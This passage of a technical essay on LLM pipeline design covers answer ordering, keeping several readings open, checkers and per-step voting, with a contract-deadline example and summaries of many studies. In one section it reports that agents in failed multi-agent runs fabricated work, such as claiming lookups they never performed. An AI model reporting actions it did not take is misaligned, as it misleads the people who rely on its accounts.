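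In this task, as in the contract question, the model has to find a few facts in a long text and then combine them. But Qwen2.5-7B is a small model that doesn't think before it replies. A reasoning model can work out the verdict before it writes the first field, so the order of the fields probably matters less. The order matters again if the designer switches thinking off to save time or money.

Even if the model writes the verdict last, the program can reorder the fields afterward so that the manager sees the verdict at the top.

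### The car wash puzzle

Instructions about style can also make a model give its answer earlier. Two small studies from 2026 use the same puzzle, in which someone who wants a clean car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Models often recommend walking, since the distance is short.

In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a ten-line prompt telling it to write down the situation, task, action and result, in that order. The model answered correctly in all 100 trials. When Jo put the same four steps inside the 60-line prompt of a job-interview coaching product, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and six of 20 with another.

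The longer prompt includes the instruction "Lead with specifics" and a target of 30 to 60 words. Jo thinks such instructions made the model state its conclusion before working through the four steps. One reply from a separate manual test began "Short answer: Walk", worked through the steps, pointed out that the car had to be there, and ended by advising the user to drive.

That reply shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it caused the failures. The two prompts differ in dozens of ways, and the long one also has the model play a candidate in a job interview. To find the cause, Jo would have had to remove one instruction at a time. The safer lesson is that a designer should test a reasoning instruction inside the full prompt the pipeline will use.

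The second study shows that writing the steps first isn't always enough. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested the puzzle on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in 210 trials. With random sampling, the model recommended walking in 85% to 100% of trials under every prompt, even when it could think for up to 4,096 tokens. The four-step format, with the same wording that had worked on Claude, produced the wrong answer every time, with thinking on or off.

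Jo suggests that the "action" step may commit the model to a choice. In one trial, the model discussed walking speed, weather and effort, and briefly raised the possibility that the car was already near the car wash, but did not settle this. Asking for the reasoning first gave the model a chance to find the decisive fact, but the prompt did not include a question about it.

Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, found a similar pattern when they had Qwen2.5-VL-7B reason before answering multiple-choice questions about images. They cut off the reasoning at several points and measured which option the model favoured. In 33.8% of the wrong answers, the model had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning and kept it to the end.

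Both car wash studies rest on one trick question, so their percentages are weak evidence about contracts. The studies are most useful together, because the same wording succeeded completely on one model and failed completely on another.

### Delaying the answer and nothing else

Moving an ordinary model's answer to the end also changes the prompt and the text that comes before the answer. Diffusion models, the kind that filled in Sudoku cells in a chosen order, allow a cleaner test because the experimenter can keep the prompt and layout the same and change only when the model fills in the answer.

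In *Answer First, Reason Later* (August 2026), Yeom, Sok and colleagues gave language models 640 school mathematics questions, each with four options. The page had 280 blanks for reasoning, followed by one blank for the letter of the answer. Without intervention, the models filled in the letter almost immediately, even though it came last on the page. LLaDA-8B typically did so 2% of the way through, and Dream-7B less than 1%.

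In the main condition, the software kept the answer blank closed until about halfway through. Delaying any blank might change the result, so in a comparison condition the software closed one reasoning blank that the model would have filled about as early as the answer blank.

| Model | No delay | One reasoning blank delayed | Answer blank delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
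| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer raised accuracy by 2.5, 2.2 and 13.9 points more than delaying a reasoning blank. Nothing else changed, so this is the most direct evidence that the timing of the answer affects accuracy.

The effect may depend on having a reserved space for the answer. When Dream-7B solved competition mathematics problems without one, it typically fixed its answer 42% of the way through. Yeom and colleagues also reject the general rule that fixing the answer later is better. Forcing the models to fill in text roughly from left to right made no measurable difference on two sets of programming tasks, where the answer and the working are the same text. Diffusion models differ enough from ordinary language models that the size of the gains probably won't carry over.

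They also tested adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt for LLaDA-8B on 1,069 mathematics questions without a reserved answer space. The model wrote more reasoning, but the share of replies in which it fixed its answer before most of that reasoning rose from 15.9% to 24.5%, and accuracy fell from 76.9% to 74.3%.

### Rewriting the contract prompt

Here is a prompt for the manager's question that invites most of these problems.

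```
You are a contracts adviser. Be brief and lead with the answer.
May this firm end its supply contract on 1 March without penalty?
Return these fields:
  verdict: yes or no
  reasons: two or three sentences
[the 60-page contract and the dates of the notice]
```

A better version uses at least two calls. The full pipeline divides the same work into five stages, but two are enough to show the wording. The first call requests only findings.

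```
Copy out, word for word and with page numbers, every passage about
  - ending the contract
  - how to send a notice, and when a notice takes effect
  - fees for ending the contract
Search the whole contract, including the general sections.
Write "none found" for any topic without a passage.
[the 60-page contract]
```

The second call starts with an empty context and asks for the verdict last.

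```
A manager asks: "May this firm end its supply contract on 1 March
without penalty?"
Use only the passages and dates below. Fill in the fields in order.
  starting_event: what starts the ninety days, and the words that show it
  deadline: the last day on which that event could happen
  actual_date: the day on which it did happen
  missing: any fact you still need, or "nothing"
  verdict: yes, no, or not determinable yet
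[the passages from the first call and the dates of the notice]
```

The first call contains neither the manager's question nor a field for a verdict, so the model has no question to answer early. Stages that interpret the contract need the question, but the designer can include it as background and leave out any field for the answer. None of these experiments tested this setup, so some outputs are worth reading to check that no verdict has appeared in another field.

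The second call no longer includes the instruction to lead with the answer, and it places the verdict after the three results that determine it. For this contract, the model should write "receipt by the supplier", "1 December" and "3 December" before the verdict.

The field for the starting event is an open question that names the decisive fact. The four-step prompt in the car wash studies never named the fact that decided its case. A question like "Do the ninety days run from posting?" would suggest an answer and call for "yes" or "no" as the first word. For the same reason, AlphaCodium has the model regenerate a doubtful test instead of asking whether the test is correct. A designer can write such a field only after working out which fact decides the case, so good wording depends on having split the task well.

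The option "not determinable yet" gives the model an alternative to guessing. It needs a limit, because Claude and MedGemma-27B often kept waiting in MINT when they already had the whole case. The program can treat this verdict as a request for whatever is listed in the "missing" field, search for it once or twice, and then return "not known" to the manager. The designer can use old contracts with known answers to count how often the model chooses this option when the passages settle the question. If that happens often, the designer can drop the option from the final attempt and compare the results.

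The program should act on the verdict only after checking the other fields. If the first call missed page 52, the model has no words to quote for the starting event, and the program can detect an empty or invented quotation more easily than a wrong "yes".

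## Keeping several candidate answers open

Asking for the verdict last keeps the manager's final answer open, but a pipeline can still commit too early to an intermediate result, such as reading the ninety days as running from posting. To keep other readings open, the designer must decide how many to keep, how to make them differ, how to rank them, what evidence would distinguish them, and when to stop.

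### The cost of an early wrong move

In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) measured how much a wrong start lowers accuracy. They gave the reasoning model DeepSeek V3.2 about the first 15% of a correct solution to a puzzle and asked it to finish. They then compared this with an opening that went wrong at the first move but had not yet visibly broken a rule. On 300 Bridges puzzles, in which the player connects numbered islands, the wrong opening lowered accuracy by 20.8 points. On Undead, a puzzle about monsters and mirrors, it lowered accuracy by 11.3 points.

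A further condition showed the model two wrong paths, each followed by a return to its starting point, and this had no measurable effect. In these puzzles, then, a wrong path did harm only when the model had to build on it. Prompts that encouraged planning or demonstrated recovery from mistakes didn't significantly improve results on hard Bridges puzzles in any of 11 versions. The experiments cover one model and two puzzles, but they suggest that the surrounding program should keep the alternatives, because telling the model to stay flexible may not work.

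Tree of Thoughts, a method from 2023, kept several candidate answers open by having the model propose several next steps at each point while a search program outside the model chose which to extend. This method needs many model calls. *TSLM* (Kim, Doo and Seo, 2026) reports that Tree of Thoughts solved 32% of arithmetic puzzles with an 8-billion-parameter model, even when any of 100 end points could count as the answer. It also reports that the same model solved all of the puzzles once trained to write out the branches itself.

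### Three ranked diagnoses

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is a more recent example, from medicine. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with a summary of two or three sentences. A separate model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific question or test order. The system can diagnose only once, so the diagnosis is irreversible. A third model then compares the system's diagnosis with the published one.

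A single language model plays five roles. The right-hand column shows what each role could do for the contract. We have added a third reading of the contract, in which the ninety days run from the supplier's written acknowledgement.

| Role | In MAI-DxO | For the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the list | Rank the three most likely diagnoses and update their probabilities after each finding | Rank posting, receipt and acknowledgement |
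| Choose tests | Order up to three tests that best separate the leading diagnoses | Search for words on when a notice takes effect |
| Challenge the leader | Look for contrary evidence and for tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis | Look for words that would rule out posting |
| Limit costs | Propose cheaper ways to get the same information | Search the contract before paying a lawyer |
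| Check the form | Confirm that test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent | Confirm that quoted words appear in the contract |

In one case, a 63-year-old woman was short of breath and had thickened tissue around her heart and kidneys. The panel ranked IgG4-related disease first, Erdheim-Chester disease second and lymphoma third. It ordered a cheap blood test for IgG4, which is often high in IgG4-related disease. The result was normal, so the panel moved that disease to third place. It then ordered a biopsy and leg-bone X-rays, which would look different in Erdheim-Chester disease and lymphoma.

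A test is useful if the candidates predict different results. Clause 14 of the contract fits all three readings, so rereading it can't change their ranking, but reading page 52 can. The pipeline also needs to distinguish only between candidates that lead to different answers. The notice was on time if the ninety days run from posting and late under the other two readings, so to answer this manager, the pipeline only needs to determine whether the period runs from posting.

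The result in the IgG4 example was not in the published case. Nori and colleagues had the gatekeeper invent missing results because the reply "not available" indicated to the system that it was on the wrong track. This is a weakness, because the gatekeeper has access to the final diagnosis, and a result invented to fit the case may point towards it. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

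### What the panel gained

These are the results with OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Costs cover consultations and tests, not computing.

| Set-up | Correct diagnoses | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels, with another to choose the diagnosis | 85.5% | $7,184 |

For a strong reasoning model such as o3, a single panel mainly saved money. With a budget, the panel solved about four more cases than o3 alone, at less than a third of the cost. Without a budget, its accuracy gain was not statistically significant, but the gain from several panels was. Models from several companies improved by an average of 11 points, and weaker models gained most.

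In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. o3 alone fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel listed poisoning by something in the hospital as a possibility in its first round, asked the patient about hand sanitiser, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

MAI-DxO also has an instant-answer variant, which diagnoses from the opening summary alone, and a variant that can ask questions but not order tests. Because these variants limit how much evidence the panel can collect, comparing them with the full panel measures the value of more evidence, not the value of keeping three diagnoses open.

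Nori and colleagues compare the panel's 80% with an average of 19.9% for 21 physicians, at $2,963 per case. The physicians had a median of 12 years' experience, but all were generalists, who would normally refer many such cases to a specialist. They couldn't use search engines, language models or other online sources, partly because the cases are published online. They worked on only the 56 most recent cases, but the panel scored 83.9% on those, so the choice of cases doesn't explain the gap. The comparison is fair for an unaided generalist facing a rare disease, but not for a hospital. All the patients were ill, so the test doesn't measure how often the panel would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

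### Which role did the work

Nori and colleagues compared the whole panel with a short prompt that told the model to order tests, ask questions and then diagnose, but they did not remove the roles one at a time. The gain could come from the ranked list, the role that challenges the leading diagnosis, the attention to cost, or simply more detailed instructions. After reading cases in which the panel and the short prompt disagreed, they credit the list and the challenger, but reading cases can't show how much each contributed. They also did not compare a list of three diagnoses with a list of two or five.

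*Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026) tested another diagnostic pipeline by adding components one by one to GPT-4.1-mini on 1,000 heart cases. Accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.4% when the model first profiled the patient and planned, and then to 86.7% with a stage that guided the search for a diagnosis. Adding a debate between opposing positions left accuracy at 86.3% but brought the written output closer to the reference text. *VeriDx* (2026) reports that, in its diagnostic pipeline, removing the profiles of competing diseases hurt overall performance most, while removing the explicit step for excluding alternatives had a smaller effect on accuracy.

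So having competing candidates seems to matter more than arguing about them. Neither experiment used MAI-DxO's prompts, though, and a challenger that can order a new test may achieve more than one that can only debate. For the contract, the challenger should be told to find a passage that would defeat the leading reading rather than write a case against it.

### Getting candidates that differ

Asking the same question three times is the easiest way to get three readings, but they may all be the same. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave six open models puzzles with two to six correct solutions and sampled each puzzle 32 times. Every model tended to repeat one solution. On the symbolic puzzles, that solution's share of the valid answers was 21 to 47 percentage points higher than an even spread would produce, and different models often repeated the same one.

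The models could still find the other solutions. When an added clue left only a rarely chosen one, the three models examined most closely produced it in at least 95% of attempts on average. They seemed to favour whichever solution an orderly search would reach first, so Hou and Tang changed the order in which the prompt presented the facts and labels. They measured the variety of the answers as

1 / (B × Σ q²)

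where B is the number of correct solutions and q is each one's share of the valid answers. If a puzzle has four solutions and the model alternates between two of them, the result is 1 / (4 × (0.25 + 0.25)), or 50%.

| Change to the request | Effect on variety, symbolic puzzles |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the presentation | +28 to +43 points |
| Raise the temperature by 0.25 | +2 to +7 points |
| Ask for a random choice among the solutions | −3 to +2 points |

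Shuffling also worked on natural-language logic puzzles, graph colouring and trip planning. It did not work on calendar scheduling, where most of the models favoured the earliest free time regardless of the order in which the prompt listed the meetings. The designer has to find out what determines the favoured answer in each task.

In the contract pipeline, one call could put clause 14 first and another could put page 52 first. This loses some of the benefit of ordering passages as the reasoning uses them, so it suits the stage for listing readings better than the stage for judging them. Hou and Tang's puzzles had several right answers, but the contract has only one, so variety can fill the list with wrong readings even as it improves the chance of including the right one. A more direct method is to ask for readings that differ on a named point, in this case which event starts the ninety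 days.

### Later attempts and separate attempts

Some researchers argue that the extra candidates aren't worth having. Reasoning models often work out more than one solution before they reply, and Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) conclude in *FoE* that the first is usually the best. One mistake leads to others, so the errors in a solution form trees, hence the title, which stands for "Forest of Errors". Qwen3-8B's first solutions to competition mathematics problems contained 6.9 such trees on average, compared with 8.1 in later ones.

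Jiang and colleagues examined the problems from the same mathematics test on which Qwen3-32B's first and later solutions were not both right. The answer went from right to wrong in 13.0% of these problems and from wrong to right in 7.1%. Both solutions were wrong in the remaining 79.9%. On such graduate-level science questions, the answer went from right to wrong in 14.1% and from wrong to right in 3.1%.

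These percentages exaggerate the harm because they leave out every problem on which both solutions were right. The paper gives a better estimate by testing what happens when most later solutions are removed. Software stopped the reasoning once the model's answer had stabilised, and no score changed by more than 0.2 points across seven models and five tests. The later solutions therefore mostly wasted tokens. Qwen3-32B used 42% fewer tokens on competition mathematics without them.

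Candidates can also come from separate calls, each of which starts without the earlier answers. By contrast, a later attempt in the same context can inherit the earlier one's mistakes, as the work on self-conditioning would predict. In a related result, Hou and Tang found that keeping an earlier answer in the conversation raised one model's rate of repeating it by 15 to 33 percentage points. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama solved 47.8% of the competition problems in single attempts and 56.7% when it took the most common answer from 64 separate attempts, a method the next section covers. The only MAI-DxO set-up that made o3 significantly more accurate also ran several panels separately, though it ordered more tests than a single panel did.

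The contract pipeline can generate its readings in separate calls and merge duplicates. A single call that lists several readings takes less compute, and it can avoid repetition because the earlier readings are in the model's context. The model should list all the readings before it argues for any of them.

### How much a checker adds

Extra candidates help only if something can identify the right one. Suppose a pipeline lists three readings for each of many contracts. The right reading is first on 60% of the lists, second on 15% and third on 10%, and it is missing from the other 15%. As in AlphaCodium, the ranking determines only the order in which a checker examines the readings. The pipeline returns the first reading the checker accepts and abstains if the checker rejects all three.

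Let a be the probability that the checker accepts a right reading and b the probability that it accepts a wrong one, with each decision independent of the others. To return the right reading, the checker must reject every wrong one above it:

right = a × [0.60 + 0.15(1 − b) + 0.10(1 − b)²]

The pipeline abstains if the checker rejects the right reading and two wrong ones, or three wrong ones:

abstained = 0.85(1 − a)(1 − b)² + 0.15(1 − b)³

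All other cases end in a wrong answer. A good checker accepts 90% of right readings and 10% of wrong ones:

- right = 0.9 × (0.60 + 0.135 + 0.081) = 73.4%
- abstained = 0.85 × 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.15 × 0.729 = 17.8%
- wrong = 100% − 73.44% − 17.82% = 8.7%

A weak checker accepts 70% of right readings and 50% of wrong ones:

- right = 0.7 × (0.60 + 0.075 + 0.025) = 49.0%
- abstained = 0.85 × 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.125 = 8.3%
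- wrong = 100% − 49.00% − 8.25% = 42.8%

Without a checker, a pipeline that always returned the first reading would be right 60% of the time and wrong 40%. The good checker is a large improvement on this, but the weak one gives fewer right answers and slightly more wrong ones. The results by position show why.

| Position of the accepted reading | Good checker: right | Good checker: wrong | Weak checker: right | Weak checker: wrong |
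|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54.00% | 4.00% | 42.00% | 20.00% |
| Second | 12.15% | 2.85% | 5.25% | 15.25% |
| Third | 7.29% | 1.89% | 1.75% | 7.50% |

With the weak checker, going beyond the first reading adds 7 points of right answers and almost 23 points of wrong ones. With the good checker, an accepted reading is right 93% of the time if it was first, 81% if second and 79% if third. All three rates exceed the 75% threshold for a wrong-answer penalty of 3. Only the first exceeds the 90% threshold for a penalty of 9, so at that penalty the pipeline should check only the first reading and abstain if the checker rejects it.

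Generating more candidates can't repair a poor checker. If a pipeline keeps drawing new answers until one passes, and each draw is right with probability p, the share of returned answers that are right is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

This formula doesn't include the number of draws, so on a hard question with p = 0.2, the share is 69% with the good checker and 26% with the weak one, even after a thousand draws. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) argues more generally that any checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers sets an upper limit on accuracy.

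The example's probabilities are invented, and real decisions may not be independent, because a wrong reading that convinced the model that wrote it may also convince the model that checks it. Checkers can be even weaker than the second one in the example. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), model judges about as capable as GPT-4.1 passed at least 9 of 11 agent runs in which people had confirmed that the agent committed too early.

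The value of keeping lower-ranked candidates also varies. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) tested CaBot, a diagnostic system, on 72 rare-disease cases. CaBot ranked the accepted diagnosis first in 48.6% of cases and listed it somewhere in 63.9%, so a perfect checker of its lists would have gained 11 cases. Only one of those 11 was among the 26 cases with a diagnosis from a full evaluation, where CaBot listed the accepted diagnosis 13 times and ranked it first 12 times. The other ten were among the 46 cases where the accepted diagnosis was only a suggestion from a review of the records. A designer can make the same count on old contracts before adding a third candidate.

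### When to commit

MAI-DxO commits to a diagnosis when its certainty passes a threshold. That requires a reliable estimate of certainty, which language models often lack. An alternative is to consider how hard a commitment would be to undo.

Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRewind*, built such a gate for research agents, programs that search the web repeatedly and write a report. Before the agent adopts a conclusion, a second model helps to estimate four quantities between 0 and 1: how far the conclusion narrows the open hypotheses (N), how much of the known evidence contradicts it (K), how much later work an error would spoil (W), and how likely the planned research is to expose an error (C). The risk is

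(N + K + W)/3 × (1 − C)

The gate blocks the commitment if the risk is above 0.35. Suppose the contract pipeline is about to adopt the posting reading before anyone has looked at page 52, with N = 0.9, K = 0 and W = 0.6. If no later stage will reread the contract, C is 0, the risk is 0.5 and the gate blocks it. If a later stage will search for contrary passages, C might be 0.8, which lowers the risk to 0.1 and lets the pipeline adopt the reading provisionally. Abaskohi and colleagues did not test how accurate the estimates are.

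When a GPT-4o agent started from a single hypothesis, later evidence overturned 31.7% of the conclusions it adopted. Ranking five competing hypotheses and starting from the best reduced this to 24.0%, but starting from the worst raised it to 46.4%, so ranking helps only if the ranking is good. With a single starting hypothesis, the gate alone lowered the rate to 14.5%.

Withdrawing conclusions after contrary evidence arrived left the rate at 31.2%, but this comparison is unfair because the rate still counts withdrawn conclusions. A better measure is the share of reference findings that reached the final report. On one of the two benchmarks, using the gate alone to block early commitments raised this share from 16.2% to 19.0%, while withdrawal alone raised it to 17.8% and using both raised it to 19.6%.

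If the pipeline has an automatic test, the stopping rule can be simpler. *HDLFORGE* (Abdollahi, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that writes chip designs. A small model makes three plans and four candidate designs for each. The pipeline discards designs that don't compile, ranks the rest by short simulations and code warnings, and runs the full test on the best. After each attempt, it uses the test results and the number of attempts left to score the small model's chance of success. If the score falls below 0.5 or five attempts have failed, it passes the problem and a summary of the failures to a much larger model for one final attempt. The contract pipeline could pass an unresolved reading to a lawyer in the same way.

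A designer should first find out whether early commitment is a problem in the task. *VeriDx* reports that models tended to stop too soon when nothing checked whether they had enough evidence. But in simulated customer service, with the same two models in both domains, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* found premature commitments in 19.3% of airline conversations and only 0.8% of retail ones, so a gate would have had almost nothing to prevent in retail.

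For the contract, the pipeline can sensibly start with three readings and one targeted search. It can commit to a reading when it has a quotation that supports that reading and rules out every other reading that would change the manager's answer. Otherwise it should abstain and list the remaining readings, so that the manager or a lawyer can ask the supplier which one it accepts.

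## Checking intermediate results before passing them on

Suppose a pipeline has eight stages, as AlphaCodium does, and each succeeds 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and nothing repairs them, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.95^8, or about 66%. To reach 95% overall, each stage would have to succeed 99.4% of the time.

A checker between stages can improve these odds. Suppose the program reruns a stage whenever the checker rejects its output, each rerun also has a 95% chance of success, and the checker never rejects a correct result. If the checker catches half of the wrong results, the chance that all eight stages succeed rises from 66% to 81%. If it catches 80%, the chance rises to 92%.

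Checkers differ mainly in how much they depend on the model that produced the result. This table lists five checkers from strongest to weakest. The order is a judgement, since none of the experiments below compares all five on the same task.

| Checker | Use on the contract | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Executable test | A program counts back ninety days from 1 March | Whether the period starts with posting or receipt |
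| Source text | A program looks for each quotation on the cited page | A relevant passage that the model never quoted |
| Fresh model call | A new call reads page 52 without seeing the earlier answer | A misreading that both calls share |
| Agreement among samples | Several calls name the starting event, and the program takes the most common answer | A misreading that most calls share |
| The same model rereading its work | The model reviews its answer in the same conversation | An error that its earlier text makes plausible |

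### Tests and source texts

A model can use executable tests to check its plan before it writes the program. In *Planning-Driven Programming* (Lei, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the model works through its plan on each visible test, writes down every intermediate value, and compares the last one with the known output. If the finished program then fails a test, the model compares the program's actual values with the ones it wrote down. In one example, the plan was to sort a list in descending order and then reverse it, and the comparison showed that the program had left out the reversal.

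With GPT-3.5, this pipeline solved 89.0% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 74.4% for a direct attempt and 82.9% for a debugger that also used the program's actual values but had no checked plan. However, the model itself reviews the intermediate values in each plan, and only the last value has an independent check.

When no test exists, a program can check a draft against source documents. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) outlines a procedure in which the model writes a question about each claim in the draft and answers it from a set of documents. If confidence in the answer is low, the program fetches more documents and asks again. The user sees a flag on any claim that still lacks support.

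A simpler rule is to store no claim without a source. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several model-driven agents shared a task, using a Claude model to annotate each run. In 25 of the runs, the first fault was a fabrication, such as a lookup that an agent reported but never performed. According to the model's annotations, a sourcing rule would have been the most direct remedy in 20 runs, most of which were among these 25. The contract pipeline can apply the rule by rejecting any finding that lacks a page number or an exact quotation, though a model or a person still has to check whether the passage is relevant.

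### Checking in a separate context

If a model has to do the checking, it should not see the answer it is checking. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence for this in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. In their method, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to test its claims, answers them, and revises the draft. For example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York, but correctly answered Chicago when asked where she was born.

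Dhuliawala and colleagues tested three ways for Llama 65B, a model from early 2023, to answer the questions: in the same context as the draft, in one separate call without the draft, or in a separate call for each question. The figures show the share of listed names that were right or, for biographies, the share of facts that an automatic fact-checker found supported.

| Where the model answered the questions | Names, easier lists | Names, harder lists | Facts in biographies |
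|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Same context as the draft | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| One separate call | 36% | 21% | Not tested |
| A separate call for each question | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |

Both separate versions beat checking in the same context. The difference between the two is too small to matter with fewer than 60 test questions for each kind of list. For the biographies, adding a call that compared each answer with the draft raised the score to 71.4%.

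The checking also removed some correct answers. On the easier lists, checking in one separate call cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but it cut correct ones from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of more than a third. The loss was smaller for biographies, where the best version reduced unsupported facts from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography and supported ones only from about 9.3 to 8.8.

The method works because a narrow question is easier than the original one. In the drafts for the easier lists, only about 17% of the names were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. When the questions were asked in separate calls, open questions did slightly better than yes/no questions, with 22% of the names right compared with 19%.

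Evidence from newer models is more modest. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text by Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same model review them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors a review found with the share of its findings that were right. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. The fresh session's lead over the single review could be due to chance.

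The fresh reviews found only 27% of the planted errors. This may be because Song used a general review prompt, while Chain-of-Verification checks one claim at a time. For the contract, "When does a notice take effect under this passage?" is probably a better check than "Review this analysis."

A different model may notice different errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment in which one fresh review by Claude and one by a model from another company caught 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude caught 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, so part of the gain may come from using a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better at reviewing Claude's work than Claude was.

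### Voting on each stage

A program can sample several results and compare them instead of judging just one. Self-consistency samples several chains of thought for the same question and returns the most common final answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) presents MAKER, a pipeline that votes on each step instead of on the final answer. MAKER keeps sampling a step until one answer has k more votes than any other.

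To find out how reliable this is, suppose each sample is right with probability p and every wrong sample gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins contains some number w of wrong votes and w + k right ones. Its probability is

p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w

Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. Its probability is

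p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k)

The first probability is (p/(1 − p))^k times the second, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so the odds in favour of the right answer are also (p/(1 − p))^k to 1. The probability that the step succeeds is therefore

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.95, the odds against an error are 19 to 1 when k is 1 and 361 to 1 when k is 2. The table applies the rule to the eight stages, assuming errors are independent.

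| Required lead (k) | One stage succeeds | All eight succeed | Average number of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 95% | 66% | 8 |
| 2 | 99.7% | 98% | 18 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 27 |

Voting only on the final answer is less efficient than voting on each stage, which stops an error before other stages build on it. A single run through all eight stages has a 66% chance of success, and for a yes/no question such as the manager's, all wrong runs give the same wrong answer. Voting on complete runs until one answer leads by 2 raises the chance of success to only 80% and takes about 29 calls on average.

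Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. With k = 3, MAKER completed the puzzle without an error.

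The required lead had to be that high because, if each sample has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the formula gives the whole run a 35% chance of success with k = 2 and 99.9% with k = 3. Most steps needed only three votes, but one needed 18.

MAKER also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. About 10% of replies longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with around 0.1% of shorter ones. Few replies were discarded, so the average error rate hardly changed. The main benefit was fewer steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, which are the steps where voting is most likely to fail.

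The result depends on four conditions, and the contract pipeline meets them only in part.

- **A known plan.** The prompt contained a strategy that solves the puzzle, so the model only had to carry it out. Voting can't supply a stage that the designer left out.
- **p above 0.5.** If p is 0.4 and all wrong samples agree, voting with k = 3 lowers the chance of success to 23%. If the wrong answers differ, the right one can still win with less than half of the votes.
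- **Weakly correlated errors.** In two separate trials on the same 10,000 steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice.
- **Exact matching.** A program can compare two moves, or two dates, character by character. Two descriptions of the same reading of clause 14 will probably use different words, so the program would need another model call to decide whether they match.

Voting therefore suits the stage that extracts the dates better than the stage that interprets the contract.

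### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

Voting removes only errors that vary from sample to sample. Suppose each stage is still right 95% of the time, but 3 of the 5 percentage points of error come from inputs the model misreads every time. Voting can't correct those errors, so the chance that all eight stages succeed is at most 0.97^8, or about 78%, however many votes the program collects.

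Using different models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models judged how events in prediction markets had turned out, and each was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. Voting improved accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the models tended to fail on the same questions. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) calls this pattern "confabulation consensus" and names shared training data as one cause. Song cites an analysis of a public leaderboard in which, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

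Examining the model's internal states doesn't distinguish agreement on a right answer from agreement on a wrong one either. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta had an agent based on Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions that required searching for evidence, with ten runs per question. At the fourth step of each run, they recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that one of its layers computes while processing the text, and measured how similar these states were across each question's ten runs.

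When runs of the same question had more similar states, their number of steps varied less (a correlation of −0.35). Much of this correlation arose because the runs had found the same evidence. But similarity did not show whether the answer was right. It averaged 0.903 on the 62 questions that the agent usually got right, and 0.932 on 21 questions where it usually gave the same wrong answer. The two groups overlapped, and the difference could be due to chance.

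Mehta and Datta also told the agent to commit to a strategy, to make it more consistent. The number of steps varied 28% less than with a neutral instruction of the same length, but accuracy was about the same (90.8% against 90.2%). A designer who measures only consistency could mistake this for an improvement. Even when the samples agree, the pipeline needs a test or a source text to check the result against.

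### A model rereading its own answer

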